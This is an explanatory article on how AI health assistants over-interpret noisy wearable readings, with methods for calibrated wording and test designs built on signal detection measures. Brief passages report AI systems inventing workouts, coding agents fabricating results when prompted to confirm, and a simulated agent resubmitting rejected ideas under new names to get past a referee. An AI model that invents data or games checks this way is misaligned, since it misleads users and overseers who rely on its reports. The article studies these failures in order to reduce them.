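Most of the complaints in TechRadar's *'Nonstop lies from the AI'*, published in August 2026, concern data that Google's app allegedly invented, rather than real readings that it over-interpreted. Fitbit owners reported that the app described workouts that had never happened, and one said that it had analysed their exercise form, which their tracker cannot measure. Users can recognise an imaginary workout because they know they didn't do it. They can't tell whether their underlying heart rate has risen by 2 beats per minute, so over-interpretation will probably produce fewer complaints even if it is more common.

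Timmerman Report's *The Narrative Machine* (2026) describes a case closer to an invented trend. An engineer in India combined his calendar with his heart rate data and asked Claude which colleague was causing him stress. Claude named a co-worker as a "prime suspect".

The colleague may really be stressful, but the question was based on the assumption that somebody was, and one colleague will always have the highest average. Suppose the engineer met each of ten colleagues four times, and his heart rate varied between meetings with a standard deviation of 6 beats per minute, regardless of who was there. The highest of the ten averages would typically be 4.6 beats per minute above his usual rate by luck alone. Checking many measures and reporting the most striking one creates the same problem, but here a false alarm could damage a working relationship.

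### The case for automatic comments

Without an app's comments, people still have to interpret their readings, and they aren't very good at it. In Bishara and colleagues' experiment, ordinary adults saw an effect in a third of graphs that contained only independent noise. An app that correctly told them a rise was within their usual range would prevent false alarms they would otherwise raise.

Raw numbers can also be distressing. Before he used AI, Julian Flieller, a runner in the Timmerman Report article, found that a heart-rate variability of 60 gave him "more stress than clarity". He now gives his readings to Claude and asks what they mean for his training. OpenAI quotes an early user with several overlapping conditions, who says that ChatGPT turned scattered records into a clear timeline and helped the user explain them to physical therapists and trainers. OpenAI chose that testimonial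 for its own announcement, so it doesn't show how typical the experience is, but the benefit is plausible and doesn't depend on detecting small changes.

The strongest medical argument for daily comments is that they can give earlier notice of real deterioration. Quer and colleagues noted that resting heart rate can rise before an infection is diagnosed, and few people would check for this every morning. An app can also detect smaller changes by comparing one eight-week period with another, if it allows for the season.

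David Shaywitz, who wrote the Timmerman Report article, is more sceptical. He tried a WHOOP strap at least twice and gave up because he learned little that changed what he did, even after WHOOP added an AI that readily interpreted the data. This is one person's experience, but it raises a fair objection to frequent comments on healthy people's readings. If there is seldom anything useful to report, even a low false alarm rate can mean that most reported changes are false.

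### False alarms and false reassurance

A false alarm does little harm if it leads someone to take an unnecessary rest day, but more if they worry for a week, book a medical appointment or abandon a training plan that was working. Google tells users to consult a healthcare provider before changing their health plans, and both companies warn that their products can make mistakes and are not for diagnosis. But these warnings apply equally to every comment, however reliable it is.

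Repeated false alarms can also make people ignore real changes. Students in Guthrie and Bishara's study became more cautious and missed more real increases when few of their practice graphs had contained an increase. A person whose app has repeatedly announced changes that turned out to be noise gets similar feedback and may well become just as cautious.

False reassurance is harder to notice because nothing prompts the person to check. In the validation dataset described earlier, Miller and colleagues' COVID-19 program missed nearly two-thirds of infected days. Just under a fifth of the days without an alarm were infected days, compared with about a quarter of all days, so the absence of an alarm was weak evidence that a person was well. If an app had displayed "your readings look normal" whenever there was no alarm, someone could have decided it was safe to visit a vulnerable relative.

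## Getting claims that match the evidence

A health app's comments would cause fewer false alarms and less false reassurance if the strength of each claim matched the evidence. Users and developers can try several methods, from rewording a question to retraining the model. Nobody seems to have compared these methods on noisy repeated measurements, so most of the evidence for them comes from related tasks.

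### Better prompts

A prompt can make a good answer more likely, although the model still does the calculation, reaches the verdict and chooses the wording. For the heart rate example, a user could write: "Here are my daily resting heart rates for two weeks. Is there evidence that my rate changed from the first week to the second? 'No clear change' is an acceptable answer. Estimate how much my readings normally vary, and report a change only if the difference between the weeks is larger than 95% of the differences that would appear if my rate hadn't changed. If you can't tell, list the readings you need."

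This prompt includes a neutral question, allows "no trend" as an answer, states a threshold and supplies the data for estimating the noise. Some evidence supports two of these elements. Permission to call numbers random reduced the false alarm rate of Ishikawa and colleagues' models from 87% to 24%. A 5% rule reduced the rate for Liu's agents to 3% or less, but it also eliminated many correct detections.

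A general request to express uncertainty is less reliable. *MetaFaith* (2025) scored how closely the decisiveness of models' answers matched the models' confidence, with random decisiveness scoring about 0.5. Without such a request, every model scored about 0.5 or lower, and many answers were fully decisive even when the model was very uncertain. Requests raised the scores by up to 0.2, but the best wording varied by model.

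A stated threshold also relies on the model to count its own comparisons correctly. Gunsilius and colleagues found that agents sometimes corrected for multiple tests without being told to, but their results were still unreliable because the set of tests they corrected for depended on the data. Suppose a model looks at 20 unchanged and independent measures, tests the three that moved most and divides the 5% threshold by three. It should have divided by 20, so the probability of at least one false alarm is about 29% instead of the intended 5%.

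### A fixed answer format

A developer can go further and require the model to fill in the same four fields every time. With a daily standard deviation of 3 from the person's past readings, and independent days, the answer for the heart rate example would be:

| Field | Answer |
|---|---|
| Observed difference | 2 beats higher (60, then 62) |
| Range expected from noise | Up to 3.1 beats in either direction |
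| Verdict | No clear evidence of change |
| What would settle it | Five weeks of readings before and five after, which would detect a real 2-beat rise about 80% of the time |

The second field requires the calculation that models often skip. It should come before the verdict, because a model writes its reply in order and might otherwise fit the noise range to a verdict it has already given. The last field has to name particular readings, which makes it harder to add the same vague caveat to every reply. These benefits are plausible but untested for this format.

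An answer format for health data needs at least five verdicts: a rise, a fall, no clear evidence of change, no change large enough to matter, and not enough information to judge. *Fisher-R1*, the project to train agents in hypothesis testing, allows only "reject" or "fail to reject" the hypothesis of no effect. "Fail to reject" covers both a person with three readings and a person whose rate has barely moved in a year.

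A required field can also lead a model to make something up. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, two agents had correctly concluded that they could not complete an analysis. Given a prompt that encouraged confirmation, they instead invented plausible results, filling the gaps with numbers from the published paper. A model that has only two weekly averages could invent a standard deviation to complete the second field. The format should accept "unknown" there and require a source for any figure.

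### Calculating the verdict in code

A program can also calculate the difference, the range expected from noise and the resulting verdict, so that the model only has to put the verdict into a sentence. The same readings then always produce the same verdict, whereas Liu's agents often gave different verdicts from one run to the next.

Research on when models decline to answer supports this division. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models stated about the same confidence however heavily a wrong answer would be penalised, which is sensible because the penalty doesn't affect whether they are right. But they failed to decline questions when they should have. Their stated confidence had not become less informative, so the problem was in how they decided whether to answer. Using an optimal rule for that decision raised Gemini 3 Flash's average score from −0.063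 to 0.007.

Software can invent trends even without a language model. *TimeCap* (2026) presents a program that captions wearable data without one, labeling a stretch of readings "increasing" or "decreasing" according to the slope of a fitted line. A line fitted to noise almost always has some slope, so a fixed rule that doesn't compare the slope with its standard error will consistently report trends without evidence of change.

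Models can also choose the wrong words after a correct calculation. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) had nine models choose words to describe the likelihood and uncertainty of simulated predictions. The models chose no better when given the exact statistics than when they had to work from 100 sampled values.

It is therefore safer for the program to choose the sentence, or at least the phrase that expresses certainty. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a list that could help. It contains phrases ranging from "I have no idea" to "without a doubt", each with up to 180 scores of how much confidence it conveys. Software can use the list to adjust the wording of a finished answer.

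A final check should compare all of the model's text with the verdict, not just words like "rise" and "fall". *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that calibration should apply to implied claims as well as literal ones. For example, "Take it easy today" implies that something has changed, even if the previous sentence correctly reports no clear evidence of a change.

### A separate referee

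A program that tests one comparison correctly can still produce too many false positives if the model chose that comparison because it looked striking. A referee is a fixed procedure, outside the model's control, that prevents this kind of selection or corrects for it.

Qu and colleagues' fixed referee tests each investment factor on later data. Its guarantee holds however the agent behaves, as long as the agent has no information about those data and can't change the size of the bets or the list of possible hypotheses. In simulations, an agent that resubmitted rejected ideas under new names got extra worthless factors past two less strict referees, but no extra ones past the fixed referee.

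For heart rates, a model might suspect a rise on 1 June, and the referee would then bet only on readings from 2 June onwards. Qu and colleagues' approximation for the waiting time becomes

days needed ≈ 2 × ln(capital required) × (standard deviation ÷ rise)²

With a required capital of 20, a daily standard deviation of 3 beats and a well-established earlier average, a real rise of 2 beats would take about 14 days to confirm, a rise of 3 about 6 days, and a rise of 10 only a day. If the app monitored 20 measures and raised the required capital to 400 to compensate, confirming the 2-beat rise would take about 27 days. That wait is acceptable for a comment on fitness but too long for detecting a mild infection.

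The referee also has to correct for autocorrelation. In Qu and colleagues' simulations, a version without this correction accepted 6.0% of worthless factors over ten years when the autocorrelation was 0.2 and 15.4% when it was 0.4. The intended maximum was 5%. Subtracting the part of each day's result that could be predicted from the previous day's brought both rates down to between 2% and 2.5%.

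This arrangement can also work without betting. Qu and colleagues tried a conventional test that ran once, 500 trading days after each proposal, and corrected for multiple comparisons. With four families of factors and a simple script making the proposals, it accepted about 16 factors per run that were too weak to cover their trading costs, compared with about 12 for the betting referee and 86 to 196 for the laxer referees. Most of the benefit therefore came from a valid test on new data. With nine families, many of them only slightly useful, the conventional test accepted about 41 weak factors and the betting referee about 10, because the betting referee set a much higher bar. The strictest referee is not always the most useful, however, since the conventional test selected a more profitable portfolio.

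Someone who wants an answer today can't wait for new readings. Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that reuses the existing data. It reruns the agent on many smaller samples and checks whether the agent picks the same analysis more often when the result looks strong. Call the ratio λ:

λ = how often the agent picks the analysis when it looks at least this strong ÷ how often it picks it overall

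By Bayes' rule, the corrected p-value is the original multiplied by λ. If an agent picks "this week against last week" twice as often when the gap looks large, λ is 2, so a p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06 and is no longer significant at the 5% level. If an agent always runs the same analysis, λ is 1 and the p-value needs no correction. In simulations, the method reduced false alarm rates from 54% or more to near 5%.

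The correction requires that the agent be run many times, that it choose analyses in a stable way, and that the user not revise the prompt after seeing results. The correction suits a large survey or years of daily readings much better than two weeks of heart rates, which provide too little data to divide into smaller samples.

### Training

Training could make a model do the right calculation without special instructions. *Fisher-R1* comes closest to this. It introduces a benchmark called P-Bench and trains two small open models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, to test hypotheses.

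P-Bench has 425 tasks based on published economics and biology papers and on biostatistics teaching materials. In each task, the agent receives a question and a dataset, chooses a statistical test, runs it in R, and reports a p-value and a conclusion. A scorer compares these with the results of the original analysis. The 222 hard tasks require a more specialised method or contain planted faults such as missing values. In one cancer dataset, GPT-5.4 detected a few extreme values but still fitted a straight line, so it reported an association that those values had created. A rank-based test correctly found no significant association.

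The training data were 8,642 simulated tasks with no effect, a borderline effect or a medium one. The models first imitated 3,851 worked solutions by Claude Sonnet 4.6. They then practised on simulated tasks, with the reward

reward = 0.9 × e^(−gap) + 0.1 × (1 if the conclusion is right, 0 if not)

The "gap" is the distance between the reported and correct p-values after converting both to standard deviations on a bell curve. The reward depends mostly on how accurately the model measures the strength of the evidence, because rewarding the conclusion alone would also reward lucky guesses.

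The table shows the average success rate on a single attempt. A "close" p-value is within 0.5 standard deviations of the correct one, so if the correct value is 0.03, anything from about 0.008 to 0.05 counts as close.

| Model | Easy: right conclusion | Easy: and close p-value | Hard: right conclusion | Hard: and close p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model before training | 61.4% | 36.3% | 37.5% | 13.2% |
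| Fisher-R1-7B | 87.0% | 65.7% | 63.4% | 30.6% |
| 14B model before training | 78.5% | 41.4% | 51.5% | 23.7% |
| Fisher-R1-14B | 87.4% | 64.2% | 65.8% | 33.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 64.7% | 58.3% | 30.5% |

The small trained models roughly matched GPT-5.4, which newer models have since overtaken. But much of the improvement from training came from finishing more tasks. In one run through all 425 tasks, the untrained 7B model had 185 operational failures and Fisher-R1-7B had 36. On the tasks each model finished, 52% of the untrained model's answers and 54% of Fisher-R1's had the right conclusion and a p-value close to the correct one. Training did improve the choice of method, reducing the share of finished tasks with the wrong method from 21% to 7%. The tasks Fisher-R1 finished may also have been harder, because they included many that the untrained model had failed to finish.

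P-Bench scores don't separate false alarms from misses, so they can't show whether training made a model better at telling real effects from noise or changed how much evidence it requires. Each task also has a single hypothesis and a fixed 5% significance level, so the benchmark doesn't test for the errors Liu's agents made when they searched many predictors and set their own standard of evidence. Researchers could adapt the design to test for invented trends by simulating autocorrelated readings of many measures, with "not enough information" as the correct answer for some of them.

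Training can also target the wording. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) trained models to match their hedges to their own confidence on factual questions. On a scale like *MetaFaith*'s, versions that hedged in words scored 0.76 to 0.78, and a version that used numbers scored 0.78 to 0.81. Models therefore seem to learn to express uncertainty in words almost as well as in numbers.

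### Sentences for different amounts of evidence

A 2-beat rise in heart rate is weak evidence for "your fitness is declining", and describing the two weeks of readings without mentioning fitness is a better correction than adding "may". *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* treats a claim as a combination of a hypothesis, a strength, a scope and a status such as "possible" or "demonstrated", and describes calibration as "not merely weakening".

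The sentences below range from a plain difference to a very probable rise. The first, second and last can be justified without knowing how common real changes are. The others require an estimate of how common they are, because a p-value is not the probability that nothing has changed. The table assumes that one pair of weeks in ten contains a real change, and that real changes are equally likely to be rises or falls and have a standard deviation of 5 beats. It also assumes that daily readings are independent with a standard deviation of 3.

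| Sentence | Gap between weekly averages | Probability of a real change |
|---|---|---|
| "Your readings differ: they averaged 60 last week and 62 this week." | Any | Not needed |
| "The difference is within your normal variation, so there is no clear evidence of change." | Up to 3.1 beats | Up to 16% |
| "Your average rose more than usual, but chance is still the likelier explanation." | 3.1 to 4.4 | 16% to 50% |
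| "Your heart rate has probably risen." | 4.4 to 5.6 | 50% to 90% |
| "Your heart rate has very probably risen." | More than 5.6 | Over 90% |
| "If your heart rate has changed, it is by less than 3 beats." | Less than 0.4 | Not needed |

The thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. If half of all pairs of weeks contained a real change, a gap of 4.4 beats would be enough to justify "very probably". If only one in ten did, and the day-to-day autocorrelation were 0.5, the gap would have to be 8.4 beats. Even then, "very probably" would apply only to the claim that the rate was higher in the second week. Saying "your heart rate is rising" would require later readings that continue upwards, and saying "your fitness is declining" would require evidence that heart rates alone can't provide.

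Laboratories have thresholds for several confidence levels, but a model can mislead readers if it turns these directly into words. *Post-analytical laboratory work*, a set of Croatian recommendations, gives multipliers for 95% and 99% confidence. *Biological variation of baseline serum cortisol concentration in healthy dogs, part 2* lists the percentage change that counts as significant at the 80%, 90%, 95% and 99% levels. For the two weekly averages, those four levels correspond to gaps of 2.1, 2.6, 3.1 and 4.1 beats. A rise of 2.7 beats would pass the 90% threshold, and a model might therefore report that the rate had risen "with 90% probability", but under the assumptions in the table, the probability of a real change would be about 11%.

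An app that knows the noise level but not how common real changes are can still give a useful number. It could write, "A gap this large appears in about one in five pairs of weeks when nothing has changed."

### Whether models' uncertainty words carry information

Models give uncertainty words roughly the same meanings as people do. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to give a percentage for each of 11 expressions. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people. They differed most on "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. The models also gave somewhat higher figures than people for "unlikely" and "improbable".

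Choosing words that fit the evidence is harder. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested nine models. The best, GPT-5.4, scored 0.96 out of 1 at describing how likely an event was, but only 0.37 at describing how uncertain the prediction was. All nine used moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain" regardless of the actual uncertainty, which is close to blanket hedging.

That test was rather harsh. For predictions near 50%, the standard deviation ranged only from 1.6 to about 7 percentage points, and a careful person might use the same phrase for much of that range. The score also penalised models for leaving some phrases unused, and another way of measuring uncertainty raised GPT-5.4's score to 0.57. But the prompt never defined "somewhat certain", and an ordinary request to comment on heart rates doesn't either. A developer who wants such phrases to be informative should define each one, as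 the table of sentences does.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models at least use hedges consistently by their own standards. They estimated a model's confidence in a statement by repeating the question and checking how often the new answers contradicted the statement. They averaged this confidence for each hedge, across 13 models and 11 sets of questions.

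Different hedges had similar average confidence, and the average for a given hedge varied across kinds of questions. For GPT-5, a hedge's average predicted the model's confidence with a typical error of 0.11 on similar questions and 0.26 on different ones. The ranking of hedges looked stable mainly because it included sentences with no hedge as a category. Without that category, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A reader may therefore learn something from whether a model hedges, but much less from whether it writes "perhaps" or "probably".

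None of these experiments used repeated measurements. Agreement between a model's repeated answers also does not prove that they are right, because a model could output "your heart rate is rising" every time when it is not.

### How readers understand the words

Even a well-chosen word can mislead, because people interpret it very differently. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, members of the public took "likely" to mean anything from below 10% to 100%. Ten of 19 professional forecasters put it at 50% or less, perhaps because even a 10% chance of triggering an avalanche seems high. Some readers might take "your heart rate has probably risen" to mean a one-in-ten chance.

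Words can also make a risk seem larger than it is. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* cites a study of 120 people taking statins. Those who saw a side effect described as "common" estimated its chance at 34.2% on average, while those who saw the equivalent number estimated 8.1%. For "rare", the averages were 18.0% and 2.1%.

A glossary may not fully solve this. In the laboratory experiment in *Words or Numbers?* (2025), even people who translated the words correctly made different decisions after reading words than after reading numbers when the likelihood was medium or high. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues also note in *Verbal probabilities* (2019) that readers often ignore separate guides to what the words mean. One format they tested puts the range in the sentence itself, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

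The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* advises against replacing experts' probabilities with words. It also recommends stating certainty about the likelier outcome. A 16% probability of a real change would become "84% certain that your heart rate has not changed", which is much harder to read as a warning. This only helps if the number is justified. A precise percentage invented by a model is worse than a vague word, because it looks like the result of a calculation.

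Longer comments can also make readers too confident. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that people generally overestimated how accurate the models were. Petridis and colleagues add that longer explanations increased people's confidence whether or not the answers were right. A paragraph about sleep, stress and recovery could therefore make a 2-beat rise more convincing without adding any evidence. According to UC Irvine (2025), Steyvers believes developers can train models to give explanations that convey uncertainty better.

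### Caution, hits and discrimination

The main objection to these methods is that caution makes a model less useful. Under Liu's 5% rule, GPT-6.1 Sol raised no false alarms but missed nearly all of the real effects. A health app that behaved like this would be useless for detecting illness, and one that hedged every comment would be little better. The objection is strongest against methods that only raise the threshold for reporting an effect, and weaker against those that give the model more information or stop it from wasting the information it has.

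| Method | Effect on the threshold | Effect on discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral question or "no clear change" option | Raises it | Probably little |
| Stated threshold | Raises it, sometimes too far | Little, unless it prompts a calculation of the noise |
| Noise level or daily readings supplied | Lets it vary with the person | Can improve it |
| Fixed answer format | Probably raises it | Can improve it if the model would otherwise skip the calculation |
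| Verdict in code | Sets it exactly | Can improve it by using the spread and removing variation between runs |
| Referee | Sets it exactly | Can improve it by using new readings |
| Training | Depends on the reward | Can improve it |

A model that asks for earlier readings can be more cautious and still miss fewer changes. Comparing one week with another detects a real 3-beat rise 46% of the time, with a 5% false alarm rate. Comparing two weeks with two weeks detects it 75% of the time at the same false alarm rate, and d′ rises from 1.9 to 2.6. Knowing each person's noise level has a similar effect. In the earlier example of steady and variable users, it raised hits from 36% to 57% at the same false alarm rate.

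Graded wording lets readers apply their own thresholds, although it doesn't improve discrimination between real changes and noise. At a gap of 4 beats, the assumptions behind the table of sentences give a 36% probability of a real change. Someone who considers a missed infection ten times as bad as a false alarm should act on any probability above 9%, and so should probably call a doctor. A healthy runner who minds both errors equally can wait for next week's readings. Both can use "about a 36% chance of a real change", whereas a yes-or-no verdict would be wrong for one of them.

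## How to test whether a model invents trends

The simplest test uses simulated series of readings, half of which have no underlying trend. Resting heart rate is a convenient example, but the same design would work for sales figures or blood tests.

### Simulating the readings

Each series covers two periods, and the program generates each reading as

reading = baseline + change + error

In a null series, the change is always 0. In the others, it is 0 in the first period and, for example, 3 beats per minute in the second. To produce autocorrelation, part of each day's error carries over to the next:

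today's error = r × yesterday's error + random shock

For a daily standard deviation of s and an autocorrelation of r, the shocks need a standard deviation of s × √(1 − r²), which is 2.6 beats when s is 3 and r is 0.5. Only the error should carry over to the next day. Matyas and Greenwood's equation is flawed because it carries over the whole reading.

| Feature | Values | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
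| Readings in each period | 7 or 28 | Does the model require a larger gap when it has less data? |
| Daily standard deviation | 3 or 6 beats | Does it use the spread? |
| Autocorrelation | 0 or 0.5 | Does drift mislead it? |
| Change | None in half of the series; 3 or 6 beats up or down in the rest | Can it tell real changes from noise? |

The first three features combine into eight kinds of series. With 100 series of each kind, 50 of them null, the test has 800 series. If a model raises false alarms on 20% of the 400 null series, the 95% interval for its true false-alarm rate is 16% to 24%. For the 50 null series of a single kind, the same rate would give an interval of 11% to 33%, so comparing kinds would require more series.

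A fuller test would add gradual slopes and short illnesses. Some prompts could give only the two averages, in which case the best reply would ask for the daily readings. *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (2026) generates similar questions from templates, using artificial series to test five skills, including "noise understanding".

Before testing a model, the researcher should run an ordinary significance test on the null series. If the errors are independent, the test should give false positives about 5% of the time. A very different rate would suggest a fault in the simulation.

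### Asking the question

Each question should start a new conversation, because earlier series might shift the model's threshold, as earlier graphs did for Guthrie and Bishara's students.

Testers should give the model each series with a neutral question, such as "Is there evidence that my resting heart rate changed between these two periods?" They could also try leading versions, such as "Why has my heart rate changed?" or the neutral question followed by "I'm sure it hasn't changed."

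A model that tends to answer "no" can look cautious. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether an action was wise, such as using a humidifier in a very dry room, and then reversed the question, for example by asking whether the action was a mistake. In four of the 16 models they tested this way, most of the apparent reluctance to act was a preference for answering "no".

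For heart rates, the two questions could be "Has it changed?" and "Has it stayed the same?" Suppose a model starts to report a change at a gap of 4 beats per minute with the first question and 2 with the second. Its threshold is then the average, 3 beats per minute, and its tendency to answer "no" raises that threshold by 1 for the first question and lowers it by 1 for the second.

If the model chooses from a list, the order of the options should vary as well. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether texts were written by AI, and their answers often depended on the order of the options.

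Running each question three times shows how often the model's verdict changes by chance. With 800 series and three wordings, this gives 7,200 replies. But the three runs on one series are not independent, because a series with no real trend that happens to rise by 4 beats can mislead the model every time. Liu therefore calculated uncertainty using the dataset as the unit rather than the run.

The temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, should stay the same throughout. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) found that changing the temperature of three small models affected both their thresholds, or how cautious they were, and how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

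### Coding the replies

A person or another model then labels the strongest claim of change in each reply as none, possible, probable or certain, using rules the researcher set beforehand.

Other errors, such as unjustified claims of stability or of a cause, need their own codes. A reply that reports a fall when the rate has risen should not count as a hit. Requests for more data also need a separate code, so that a sensible question does not count as a miss.

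### When the truth is known but the readings are ambiguous

When testers simulate the data, they know whether the underlying rate changed, but the readings may not show the change. Some series with a constant rate also appear to contain a change by chance. A model can therefore interpret a series sensibly and still be wrong.

Each series therefore needs two labels. One records whether there was a change, and the other gives the probability of a change calculated from the readings. Suppose half of the series contain a change, always of 3 beats and equally often up or down. For one-week periods with independent days and a daily standard deviation of 3, the second label would be:

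| Gap between the two averages | Probability of a real change |
|---|---|
| 0 beats | 15% |
| 2 beats | 47% |
| 3 beats | 74% |
| 4 beats | 90% |

These probabilities are higher than those for an everyday health app because real changes are more common in this test. If the researcher wants to compare the model's answers with the table, the prompt should include a sentence saying how common changes are. Otherwise, a model could reasonably assume that they are rare. *Represented but misread* used a similar sentence, which gave the share of AI-written texts as 20%, 50% or 80%.

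The calculated probabilities also show the best anyone could do. A judge who claimed a change whenever it was more likely than not would raise false alarms on 19% of null series and catch 72% of the changes, so a model with a 19% false alarm rate might be doing as well as possible with the data. For a fair comparison, testers can run a simple statistical program on the same series, set to match the model's false alarm rate, as in Liu's study.

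A test for invented trends needs to keep ambiguous series, because it largely measures how a model handles weak evidence. *FactoryBench* instead chose its excerpts from robot recordings so that the evidence of a fault was visible, which makes sense when testing whether a model can recognise faults.

### Separating the threshold from discrimination

The hit rate H and the false alarm rate F give two scores:

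d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

d′ measures how well the model distinguishes real change from noise, and c measures how strong the evidence must be before the model claims a change. c is 0 when the miss rate equals the false-alarm rate, negative when false alarms are more common, and positive when misses are more common.

Suppose a researcher adds a sentence to the prompt telling the model to be careful:

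| Prompt | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 40% | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| Cautious | 55% | 17% | 1.08 | 0.41 |

The cautious prompt cuts the false alarm rate by more than half, which would look like a great success if the test used only null data. But the model's ability to tell real changes from noise (d′) has hardly moved, while its threshold for reporting a change (c) has risen by 0.7. Overall accuracy would not show this shift in threshold, because when half of the series contain a change, accuracy is 70% with the ordinary prompt and 69% with the cautious one.

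A warning about noise could easily change a model's response bias (c) more than its ability to tell real trends from noise (d′). *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) found a similar pattern in refusals. It gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests with eight kinds of instruction, and counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm. Average c was 0.30 with instructions to refuse harmful requests and 0.55 with instructions to answer directly, and every model shifted in the same direction. Average d′ differed less consistently between instructions. This evidence is indirect, because refusing a request is a different task from judging readings.

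A small difference in d′ is hard to interpret without a confidence interval. For the ordinary prompt, the margin of error in d′ is about 0.2 with 400 series of each kind and 0.5 with 50. The formula also fails if either rate is 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of series, so zero false alarms in 50 null series counts as a rate of about 1%.

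A more serious limitation of the formula for d′ is that it assumes the evidence varies as much among null series as among series with a change. Cacioli checked the equivalent assumption for right and wrong answers to factual questions, and it failed in all 42 conditions. It could easily fail here too, because real changes differ in size and direction.

Suppose a model's hits and false alarms follow z(H) = 1 + 0.6 × z(F), where equal variation would require a slope of 1 instead of 0.6. At 40% false alarms, it would have 80% hits and a d′ of 1.1. If it became more cautious and raised only 5% false alarms, it would have about 51% hits and a d′ of 1.7. The model would seem to have become much better at recognising change, although only its threshold had moved. An alternative measure allows for a slope of s:

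d_a = √(2 ÷ (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

It gives 1.2 in both cases. Estimating s requires several pairs of hit and false alarm rates, which the coded strength of the claims can supply.

Dong and colleagues measured the threshold in another way, which suits simulated readings well. They calculated how strong the evidence was for each question, then fitted a curve:

probability of "yes" = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (evidence − threshold)))

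The slope a measures how sharply the model responds to evidence, and the threshold is the level of evidence at which half the model's replies are "yes". For heart rates, the evidence could be the absolute difference between the averages divided by its standard error. It is worth plotting the replies before fitting the curve. Dong and colleagues' models responded to whether an action would help but hardly at all to how much it would help. A model with the equivalent error here would report a change about as often for a gap of 2 beats as for a gap of 10.

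### Scoring wording and probabilities

A model's wording is informative only if stronger claims go with stronger evidence. The counts below are invented, for a test with 400 null series and 400 with a real change:

| Strongest claim in the reply | Null series | Series with a change | Share with a real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No claim of change | 240 | 80 | 25% |
| "May have changed" | 80 | 80 | 50% |
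| "Has probably changed" | 48 | 96 | 67% |
| "Has changed" | 32 | 144 | 82% |

This model's wording is informative, because the share in the last column rises with the strength of the claim. If the model hedged every claim, almost every reply would fall in the "may have changed" row. If it used the phrases interchangeably, the share would be about the same in every row.

The table also shows how much the false alarm rate depends on the coding rules. It is 40% if any claim of change counts, 20% if only "probably" and "has changed" count, and 8% if only "has changed" counts. But d′ is between 1.0 and 1.1 in all three cases, so the assumption of equal variation would be reasonable for this model.

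"Has changed" is still too strong for a claim that is right 82% of the time. If one series in ten contained a real change, the claim would be right only about a third of the time.

The researcher can also ask the model for the probability of a real change and calculate the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if there was a change and 0 if there wasn't, so lower scores are better. A stated probability of 80% scores 0.04 when the change was real and 0.64 when it wasn't. If half of the series contain a change, a model that always answers 50% averages 0.25 and one that always answers 90% averages 0.41.

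In the example where every change is 3 beats, the calculated probabilities would score about 0.165 on average, so even perfect answers wouldn't score 0. A model's expected score is 0.165 plus the average squared difference between its probabilities and the calculated ones. The model could improve its expected score by at most that average squared difference.

d′ and c are still needed when a model has a good probability score because, as Cacioli points out, the Brier score does not separate discrimination from the threshold. In Cacioli's study, Mistral's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than Llama 3's did, even though Llama 3 scored slightly better on another common measure of whether confidence matches accuracy.

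### Checking a model used as grader

People would need weeks to code 7,200 replies, so most researchers would use a model as the grader. It should code only what each reply claims, since the simulation already records whether there was a change. It should not see the readings, the true answer or the original prompt, any of which could influence its coding. Gupta and Tanwisuth showed their grader only the replies, had it grade each one three times, and sent unclear cases to a panel of models.

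Asking the grader whether a claim is true would be much riskier. In *TSQueryBench* (Sivalingam, Mandal and colleagues, 2026), six models classified explanations of artificial series as correct, partly correct or incorrect. Their accuracy ranged from 29% for Llama 3.1 8B to 72% for Qwen3 8B, while random guessing would give 33%. The weaker models scored too low to support Sivalingam and colleagues' conclusion that models can grade such explanations reliably, which they based on all six grading better than they wrote. The faults in the explanations were also errors such as wrong positions, amounts or trends, so the results give little evidence of whether a model would recognise that a correctly described difference was only noise.

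Even a good grader distorts the results if nobody corrects for its mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard correction:

corrected rate = (raw rate + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here q₁ is the share of claims of change that the grader detects, and q₀ is the share of replies without such a claim that it correctly leaves unflagged. To estimate both, people have to label a sample of the replies by hand.

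Suppose q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 85%, and the grader marks 30% of replies to null series as claiming a change. The corrected false alarm rate is (0.30 + 0.85 − 1) ÷ (0.85 + 0.90 − 1), or 20%. Without the correction, a model that never raised a false alarm would appear to have a false alarm rate of 15%. If the grader also marked 70% of replies to series with a change as claiming one, the correction would raise the hit rate to 73% and d′ from 1.0 to 1.5.

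The correction adds uncertainty. With 400 replies to null series and a human-coded sample of 100 claims and 100 other replies, the 95% interval for that false alarm rate would run from about 9% to 29%. More than half the uncertainty would come from the human-coded sample, so coding more replies by hand would narrow the interval more than simulating more series.

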